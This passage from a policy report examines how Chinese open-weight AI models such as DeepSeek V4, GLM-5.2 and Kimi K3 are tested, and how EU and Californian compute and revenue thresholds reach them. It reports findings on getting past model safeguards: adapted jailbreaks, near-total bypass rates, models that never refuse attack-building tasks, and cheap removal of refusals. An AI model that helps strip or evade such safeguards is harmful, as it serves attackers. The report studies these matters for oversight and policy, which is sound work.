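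Concordia's other results are more useful for judging an open release. V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. But its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses. Filters restored 18 to 47 points, though they only work when people use the model through a service that applies them.

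### Evaluators from rival states

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American exports and restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so Chinese developers have reason to question its neutrality. In its 2025 announcement, CAISI criticised DeepSeek not only on security but also on cost and adoption, which are commercial issues rather than safety ones.

However, there is little sign that CAISI has distorted its measurements. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reported that the model cost less than others of similar ability. It also found that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant than other open-weight models to agent-hijacking attacks. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 on ExploitBench, and its joint evaluation with AISI put the score at 24. Z.ai published no cyber results when it released the model, but it reported a similar score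 of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 when it introduced GLM-5.3 in August. Concordia, which is based in Beijing and was working for DeepSeek, agreed with CAISI that V4 Pro trailed the frontier.

The choice of models to compare leaves more room for bias. In November, A Security, an Israeli company, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 against five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The Chinese models matched or beat all five at finding flaws planted in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test included no Anthropic models, while AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the American models strongest at cyberattacks. Both comparisons can be accurate but give opposite impressions of Chinese models.

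A sceptical laboratory can repeat a test on a model with published weights if it has the questions. CAISI keeps PortBench and its safeguard tests private, which is partly justified because a developer could train a model on public questions, but this means Z.ai cannot check the results. A panel with members from several countries could inspect the questions confidentially. Washington and Beijing might also agree on testing methods. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the November APEC summit that the two governments would share ways of evaluating advanced models, but neither government mentioned this in its statement afterwards, according to dnoticias.pt.

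Payment can bias an evaluator too, and Concordia had good reason to want more work from DeepSeek. It had also written the open-weight companion to Framework 2.0 with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models in the comparison. The fixed fee and DeepSeek's lack of a veto reduce this concern, and Concordia did publish an embarrassing result.

### Hosted and downloaded copies

Results from hosted and downloaded copies of the same model are only partly comparable. CAISI tested its own copy of GLM-5.2 and warns that Z.ai's service, or another host's, might have produced different results, especially for safeguards. Hosts may also compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve the same one. Requests can also be routed to different providers, and A Security had to limit its DeepSeek runs to one provider after earlier runs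 made heavy use of fallbacks.

Evaluators should choose which version of a model to test based on the decision the results will inform. A hospital that rents GLM-5.2 from Z.ai needs to know how the hosted version behaves with its filters. A government worried about attackers should test the weights without filters, preferably after removing the trained refusals. Concordia's 40 and 12 percent figures show how misleading a report can be if it gives only one version's result.

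### Whether bad results change anything

DeepSeek's record offers some encouragement. In May 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past V4 Pro's safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). The August version was substantially safer by Concordia's measures, and DeepSeek published its release policy about a week after Concordia's report. This sequence does not prove that the tests caused either change. DeepSeek must have been preparing the 12-page policy for some time, and it may have commissioned the assessment as part of the same effort.

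CAISI reported in July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks in its tests. Z.ai added refusal training to GLM-5.3, but Irregular found in October that the newer model also refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. The Standard reported in September that Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about the sandbox incident.

Even when a developer improves its next model, the old weights remain in circulation, so tests may do more good by influencing hosts and customers. However, public criticism has not visibly reduced demand for Chinese models, whose share of OpenRouter traffic has grown rapidly since CAISI's 2025 report. Testing before release has a better chance of changing the model itself. According to Stan, Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, but this required Tencent's cooperation.

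### The proposal for assessments within 72 hours

CNAS complained in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. It proposed that the department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release. It also wanted the government to judge models' capabilities in absolute terms. Its reasoning, which is close to the case for fixed red lines, was that a model capable of an autonomous cyberattack is a threat even if an American model is better at it.

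Testers have reason to work quickly because users adopt new models soon after release. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its October release, according to Fangcun. If a warning comes a month later, companies have already built the model into their products.

But a reliable assessment takes longer than three days. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release and includes a stock-market figure from nine days after that date. Testers from two governments took a week to jointly evaluate Kimi K3, and they covered only cybersecurity. CNAS's own list of risks also includes biological weapons, censorship, espionage and economic dependence.

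A rushed test can also make a model look safer than it is. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out an instruction that Z.ai recommends. A similar oversight in a test of dangerous abilities could lead the government to wrongly reassure the public. Testers need even more time if they retrain the model the way an attacker would.

Some of the delay, however, comes after testing. CNAS found that the department had published its first three assessments weeks or months after finishing the technical analysis. A deadline for publishing completed work would shorten that delay without rushing the evaluators. The department could also issue preliminary cyber results within 72 hours, stating what it had not tested, and publish a full assessment later.

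The department would still have to choose which models to assess, since the nine Chinese companies in SemiAnalysis's count together released roughly three a week. Choosing from a general ranking could miss a small model with one dangerous specialty. Publishing the results could also help attackers, because a report that a model readily builds attacks would tell them which model to use. The government could give the details only to defenders, but outsiders would then have less evidence to check its conclusions against.

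The proposal also covers only Chinese systems. Amazon's Ergo would fall outside it, although anyone can download that model and remove its safeguards too.

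## Which developers a legal threshold covers

The CNAS proposal selects models by nationality. The European Union and California apply their laws to domestic and foreign developers alike, and use numerical thresholds to determine which developers are covered. The EU bases its threshold on the amount of computing used to train a model, while California uses both that amount and the developer's revenue. Lawmakers could also set a threshold for a model's capabilities, though neither law uses this as its main test.

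The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and developers of such models have extra safety duties. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has done so, but can argue that its model is an exception.

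California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. The law's fullest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

### Estimating training compute

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

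C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

N is often much smaller than the model's full size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, because it sends each token to 16 of its 896 specialised parts, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Using the full size in the formula would make the estimate 27 times too high.

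DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet according to SemiAnalysis, it was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o.

The calculation for Kimi K3 is less certain, because NVIDIA lists the size of its training data as undisclosed. The table instead uses the training totals for two earlier models, K2 and K2.5. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company used another 15 trillion to turn K2 into K2.5.

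| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of EU threshold | Share of California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 59% | 6% |
| Kimi K3, with K2's token count | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 10% |
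| Kimi K3, with K2.5's token count | 104 billion | 30.5 trillion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 190% | 19% |

K3 would pass the EU threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. Reaching California's would take 160 trillion, more than five times the total used for K2.5. Moonshot probably used more data for K3 than for the much smaller K2, so K3 is probably above the EU threshold and very probably below California's.

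The formula is also only approximate. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) calls its result an estimate rather than a measured total, and warns that published figures for different models cover different stages of training. Another developer's report, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), omits attention, about 2 percent of the total, from its calculation. An error of that size makes no difference for DeepSeek-V3, but the lower estimate for K3 is only 3 percent short of the EU threshold. Even good disclosure might not settle such a case, because *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about training, asks for compute to only one significant figure, which would round 9.7 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵.

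A regulator could check the result by counting chips. Each of the Beam developers' chips could perform up to 2,250 trillion operations a second, and training used 21 percent of that capacity when running steadily. At that rate, about 2,450 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. With the time lost to restarts included, average use fell to 18 percent, and the same job would take about 2,860 chips. A regulator in Brussels would need records from the data centre to check a Chinese developer this way.

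### Strong models below the thresholds

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The operation count includes post-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

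In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10²⁶ but that future models would be much bigger. But most of the 2026 models stayed below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.

The Californian law may still cover Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But a company that trained only efficient models could stay outside the law, however capable the models were and however much the company earned.

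In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left OpenAI's Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which McCandlish expects to cover more Claude models. Kimi K3 would probably also exceed this lower threshold, but DeepSeek-V3 and both earlier Kimi models would remain below it.

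One reader, backslashN, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If Anthropic used 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5.0, and methods from 2026 cut the requirement to a third, a competitor would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it. But outside estimates like these can be far off. Nesov had estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks some of them took less than 10²⁶.

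As training methods improve, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. Moonshot trained K3 about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If that gain applied generally, and a model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train with K2's methods, K3's methods would produce an equally capable model with 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold.

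### Training after pre-training, and distillation

The estimates in the table cover pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Both laws count the computing a developer does for this stage, but outsiders can easily miss it.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a method for estimating the compute used to train a model on its own answers. For a model with N parameters, generating an answer takes about 2N operations per token. A reference copy of the model then processes the same answer, which takes another 2N, and learning from the answer takes 6N, for a total of about 10N operations per token.

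Even if Moonshot pre-trained K3 on no more data than K2, about 315 billion tokens of reinforcement learning would take it past the EU threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. According to GenAI Assembling, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for K3's training and evaluation. Spread across those sandboxes, 315 billion tokens would average about 6,200 each, and one programming task can easily use more. Moonshot may not have trained K3 in exactly this way, and some sandboxes were used only for evaluation, but the calculation makes it more likely that K3 is above the threshold.

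Other companies can add training once the weights are public. A month after K3's weights came out, *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) described how the American company Applied Compute retrains the whole model for customers. Moonshot cannot include this training in its own total, and a company that modifies K3 may not know how much computing Moonshot used. Neither threshold counts computing done while a model is in use, such as when it works longer on a hard question.

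Distillation causes a different problem, because a new model benefits from the computing used to train an older one. Suppose a developer uses K3 to generate one trillion tokens of worked answers, then trains a small model with 30 billion active parameters on them. Generating the answers takes about 2.1 × 10²³ operations, and training on them takes 1.8 × 10²³. The total is about 4 percent of the EU threshold, although K3's own training probably exceeded that threshold.

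A regulator may not be able to tell whether a developer has distilled another company's model. The Decoder suggests that K3's weak results in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of such distillation, but the results could equally reflect what Moonshot chose to train for. GenAI Assembling describes distillation within Moonshot, which trained nine specialised versions of K3 and combined their abilities in one model.

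### Revenue and downloads

California's revenue test spares start-ups and universities the heaviest paperwork, and companies with revenue above $500 million can afford to hire safety staff. But revenue is a poor measure of how widely people use an open-weight model. Companies can run K3 internally without paying Moonshot, according to Interconnected, a blog on technology and business. Others can rent it from a host, and Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenRouter was already offering K3 from seven providers on 27 July 2026. Under Moonshot's licence, companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement only if they and their affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year.

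A laboratory in Singapore that earned $40 million a year from its own API would have only the lighter of California's duties, even if it trained its model with more than 10²⁶ operations and other companies used the weights to serve 20 million people. If it trained the model with less compute, it would have no duties. Alibaba's online shops put it well above the revenue threshold, so it would have the full duties as soon as it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The revenue test therefore treats conglomerates and start-ups differently, although both publish strong models.

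The test also takes effect late because it uses the previous year's revenue. A start-up whose model becomes popular in July may not face the full duties until January, long after people have copied the weights. Foreign developers' accounts can also be hard to obtain. When Epoch AI studied computing costs at Z.ai and MiniMax, neither company's published finances covered the whole of 2025.

Lawmakers could count downloads instead. But a host that downloads a model once may serve it to millions of people, while automated programs can download it thousands of times without anyone using it.

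### Other ways to choose the developers

A law could let a regulator decide which models to cover by naming them, testing their abilities, or comparing new models with the current frontier. Each method would cover some models that compute and revenue thresholds miss, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them.

| Test | When a developer knows it is covered | Work involved |
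|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually before training | Keeping records of chips and tokens |
| Revenue | When the year's accounts are complete | Little, if the accounts are reliable |
| Designation by a regulator | When the regulator decides, possibly after release | Gathering evidence and handling appeals |
| Capability | After testing | Expert tests of every candidate model |
| Distance from the frontier | When the regulator next updates the comparison | Continual measurement of all leading models |

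The EU AI Act already combines a compute threshold with designation by a regulator. The European Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users. This could cover a distilled model or a small laboratory's popular release. However, a foreign developer may suspect that the Commission designated its model for political reasons, and the designation may come only after the weights are public.

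A capability threshold comes closest to the danger lawmakers care about, but they would have to choose which ability to measure. Kimi K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). It was far behind in the British and American governments' cybersecurity tests. A threshold based on general ability might therefore cover K3 even if one based on cyberattack ability did not.

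The measurements are also uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that would take a person 12 hours, but the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a law set its threshold at 20 hours, the company could not know whether its model was above it. Tests of dangerous abilities can take much more work than running a benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum describes one in which novices simulate steps in a biological attack with and without a model's help, to measure how much difference the model makes.

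Developers can usually predict their training compute much earlier because they have to reserve chips before training starts. The EU AI Act's recitals cite this as the reason developers should know in advance that they will cross the threshold.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pre-training loss as a shared measure. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It captures efficiency improvements that a count of operations misses, but it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's report on Kaplan's article, GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o 127 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares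 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in data and in how models divide text into tokens make scores from different developers hard to compare.

Any fixed numerical threshold can also become outdated quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

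A threshold relative to the frontier would adjust automatically. If it covered every model within 10 percent of the best score on Raschka's chosen index, it would have included Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score was about 92 percent of Claude Fable 5.2's. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale measures AI ability in equal units, so "within 10 percent" has no clear meaning. A relative threshold based on training compute could miss K3. If the largest training run took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a threshold at one tenth of that would be 3 × 10²⁵, well above even the higher estimate for K3. A relative threshold would also stop covering older models as the frontier advanced, however dangerous they were.

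Lawmakers could get more certainty by using compute to decide which models to test, and test results to decide which developers have heavier duties. With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, Moonshot would probably have had to announce K3 before training it, and a test before publication could then have determined its other duties. The drawback would be more testing, including for companies whose models turn out to be harmless. Regulators would still need the power to designate smaller models, because a distilled model could be dangerous without reaching the compute threshold.

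## How the EU AI Act reaches foreign and open-weight developers

Moonshot probably used more than 10²⁵ operations to train Kimi K3, enough for the EU AI Act to presume that the model poses systemic risk. Because Moonshot is a Chinese company that publishes its weights, K3 is a good example of how far the Act extends. On paper, nearly all the duties for the most advanced models apply to K3. The European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, but it has little leverage over a company with no money, staff or major customers in Europe.

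### When a download enters the EU market

Article 2(1)(a) covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. Under Article 3(9), a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there as part of its business, even for free.

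The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these terms. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a developer places a model on the market by uploading it to a public repository or offering it through an API, a cloud service or a mobile app. A developer that uploads its weights to another company's site is still the provider. Moonshot therefore placed K3 on the EU market when Europeans could first download it, or some days earlier if they could already use its hosted service.

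The guidelines generally treat a model that produces language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Even the lower estimate for K3 is almost a hundred times that. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*.

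### The exemption for open-source models

The Act's duties depend on the model's licence and on whether the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators (Article 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
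| Copyright policy and public summary of training data (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers (Article 54) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission (Article 52) | No | No | Yes |
| Testing, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

The Commission defines "open-source" more strictly than most developers do. According to Freshfields, the licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model for any purpose, free of charge. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require companies above a certain size to pay. The developer must also publish the model's weights, its architecture and instructions for using it. The developer can still sell optional services, such as an API, alongside the free model.

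K3 would probably fail this test even if its training had stayed below 10²⁵ operations, because large companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. A model as large as DeepSeek-V3 under the MIT licence would probably pass. Its developer would then need only the copyright policy and the training-data summary, and would not have to tell the Commission anything about dangerous abilities.

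The exemption therefore favours licences that give a developer the least influence over who runs its model. The guidelines soften this by letting developers verify users' identity and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is harder to classify because its security review for large hosts has a safety purpose but singles out companies by size rather than by what they do with the model.

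A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025, as DeepSeek did with R1, has until 2 August 2027 to comply. It does not have to retrain the model if retraining is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

### The authorised representative

A foreign provider that does not qualify for the exemption must appoint a representative in the EU before it releases its model. Article 54 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide run by the Future of Life Institute) requires the representative to check that the provider has prepared the documentation and met its other duties, keep the documents for ten years, and supply them to the Commission's AI Office on request. The AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell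 the AI Office why.

Article 54's representative requirement gives the Commission a contact in the EU who is legally required to report a client that breaks the rules. It does not give the Commission access to the client's money. A company that ignores the rest of the Act can also ignore this requirement, leaving no representative to report it.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes a provider

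Most companies that adapt K3 do not take on Moonshot's duties. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added.

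For K3, the limit would be between about 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, depending on which estimate of its training compute is right. Few customers would reach that, but Moonshot used about as much compute to turn K2 into K2.5 as to train K2, so an outside company that did the same would have become a provider.

The rule works for ordinary fine-tuning, but the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the modification makes it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the longest attempts to restore a model's missing biological knowledge used only about 0.05 percent as much data as its original training. Someone who strips the safeguards from an advanced model and uploads the result would normally use far less than one third of the original training compute, although the change may affect public safety more than months of harmless training.

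### The Code of Practice

Article 55 describes providers' duties for models with systemic risk only in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter contains most of the frontier safety norms, and its other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

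Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code of Practice must write a safety framework, test the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable with a margin for error, and send the AI Office a report. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five working days of its completion, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 also requires a safety margin, but DeepSeek keeps its analysis private. If it signed the Code, it would have to show its reasoning to the AI Office.

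The Code makes some allowance for open weights. Signatories must give outside evaluators free access to their most capable versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, and publishing the weights is one way to do so. They must protect a model against theft only until they publish it. Downloaded copies are harder to monitor, so the Code suggests substitutes such as watching code repositories and social media, collecting reports from users and paying people who find faults.

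The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese developer had signed, and neither had Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. The non-signatories include four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Z.ai.

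A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. It must show by other means that it meets them, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about its practices, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code.

The missing signatures matter more for the Chinese developers than for Meta, whose large European advertising business gives the Commission a way to pressure it. The Commission gets no routine safety reports from Moonshot or DeepSeek and has weaker means of demanding them. Even a company that signs can withdraw at any time. Mistral signed and still received an F in the index, so signing is weak evidence of good practice.

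### The Commission's powers

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to use four main powers against providers of models.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Use against a foreign open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | Could reveal training data and internal tests, which the weights do not show |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Adds little for published weights, but more for source code and hosting systems |
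| Article 93 | Ask the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Applies to the provider, not to people who already have copies |
| Article 101 | Fine the provider | Hard to collect without assets in the EU |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets evaluators ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. Evaluators can also make the provider switch off logging so that it does not learn what they are testing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. In a case that may end in a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

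The Commission's scientific panel of 60 experts can prompt it to act. If a majority of the panel issues an alert about a model, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Such alerts are one way to deal with a dangerous model that falls below the computing threshold.

Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they acted intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to 15 percent of it. A conglomerate with a turnover of €100 billion could owe up to €3 billion. Press reports disagree about the maximum fine, and some give 7 percent of worldwide turnover, which is the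 limit for uses of AI that the Act prohibits.

Staffing may limit how often the Commission can use these powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people were working on AI safety before enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

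### The first requests, August 2026

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as a European representative for AI companies. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

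Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety and about 20 got questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered protection against theft by people or other AI systems, access for outside evaluators, what the company did with the evaluators' advice, and monitoring after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to the legal site Mondaq.

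In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that several Chinese companies had received binding requests (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). She did not name the Chinese companies, and it is unclear whether they got the safety questions or only the copyright ones. The difference matters because answers about training data would contain little information about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

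Article 101 allows a fine for model providers that do not comply with the AI Office's letters, although the title "Simple request for information" makes them sound optional. Simple requests are optional for finished AI systems, according to Mondaq.

By early December there was still no public sign of how the Chinese companies had replied, or of any resulting evaluation, restriction or fine. Three months is not long for a regulator's first investigation. But if a Chinese company has ignored its request, that would be the simplest case to pursue, because the Commission would not have to prove anything about the model's dangers.

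### A company with no assets in Europe

If a Chinese start-up publishes a model with systemic risk, appoints no representative and does not answer the Commission's letters, the Commission can fine it for not answering. It can probably also fine the start-up for not appointing a representative, since Article 101 covers procedural duties of this kind, according to the interpretation on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But collecting the money from a bank account in China would require a Chinese court or authority to cooperate, and the Act cannot oblige it to.

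The fine would still have some effect. The Commission has five years to collect it once the decision is final, and each attempt to enforce payment restarts that period. A company that later wanted to open a European office or sell to European banks could still have to pay. This would do little to deter a start-up with no such plans, but Alibaba has more to lose because it already does business in Europe.

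European regulators have already tried to control DeepSeek under data-protection law, which also requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative. Italy banned DeepSeek's app in early 2025, but the company did not name a representative until late May, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. In June, Berlin's data-protection office demanded that Google and Apple remove the app from their stores. By August, Google had refused, Apple had not answered, and the app was still available, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

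*DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of these cases, finds that DeepSeek eventually took meaningful steps to fix the problems. The study suggests that a small company facing many regulators at once may have dealt first with those that mattered most to it. It concludes that enforcement abroad has structural limits when a company does not prioritize the European market, but considers the representative requirement an important enforcement tool.

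The AI Act should reach downloaded models better than data-protection law does, but give regulators less leverage over their developers. Data-protection regulators could object to an app that sent Europeans' data to China, but a downloaded model running on a European company's own computers sends nothing, and the AI Act covers that model too. Regulators can threaten to cut off an app's access to customers, but a published model can be used without its developer's further involvement.

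### Withdrawing a model that people have copied

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company with a closed model can stop serving European customers the same day. A company that has published weights can close its own service and delete its download page, but existing copies would remain, and the request does not bind the people who hold them.

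The Commission therefore has the most influence before publication, and it may have only days to use it. Z.ai, for example, published GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August 2026. The rules on urgent measures had come into force four days before the announcement, so in principle the Commission could have ordered Z.ai to hold the weights back. That would have worked only if the Commission had found both a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act within those two weeks, and if Z.ai had obeyed. The ordinary procedure for a fine would have been too slow, because the company gets at least three weeks to reply.

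The Act's duty to notify the Commission can apply before training ends, which should give the AI Office more time. If Moonshot notified the Commission while still training its next model, the AI Office could ask questions months before anyone downloaded it. Whether Moonshot did so for K3 is not public.

### European customers and hosts

European companies that build products on Chinese models give the Commission some indirect influence over the models' developers. A bank that uses Qwen to screen loan applications has its own duties under the Act and can't meet them without knowing how the model works. If Alibaba doesn't provide that information, the bank has a reason to choose another supplier. The bank can also complain to the Commission through a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2026). National regulators investigating the bank's product can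 ask the Commission to use its powers against Alibaba.

These customers matter most to developers that sell them something. If the bank downloads free weights and never contacts Alibaba, Alibaba loses little when the bank stops using them. The bank may also prefer not to complain about a free model that works well, especially if complaining could get the model restricted.

Hosts have more practical control over access, but the Act's rules for models mostly do not cover them. A European cloud company that runs an unmodified copy of K3 does not become its provider under the one-third rule. The Act's duties for importers and distributors apply only to high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring and credit-scoring tools. Article 93 empowers the Commission to ask providers, but not hosts, to stop offering a model. The Commission could still ask a host informally, but it might get the same kind of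 response that Berlin got from Google.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* argues that action against DeepSeek may mainly make Europe more dependent on American companies, which would not help Virkkunen's goal of independence from both the United States and China.

### Excluding Europe by licence

The Commission's guidelines partly allow a developer to avoid the Act by forbidding use of its model in the EU. Suppose a Chinese company supplies a model to a firm in Singapore, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Germany. The Chinese company is normally the model's provider under the Act. But if it has clearly excluded use in the EU, the Singaporean firm becomes the provider instead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

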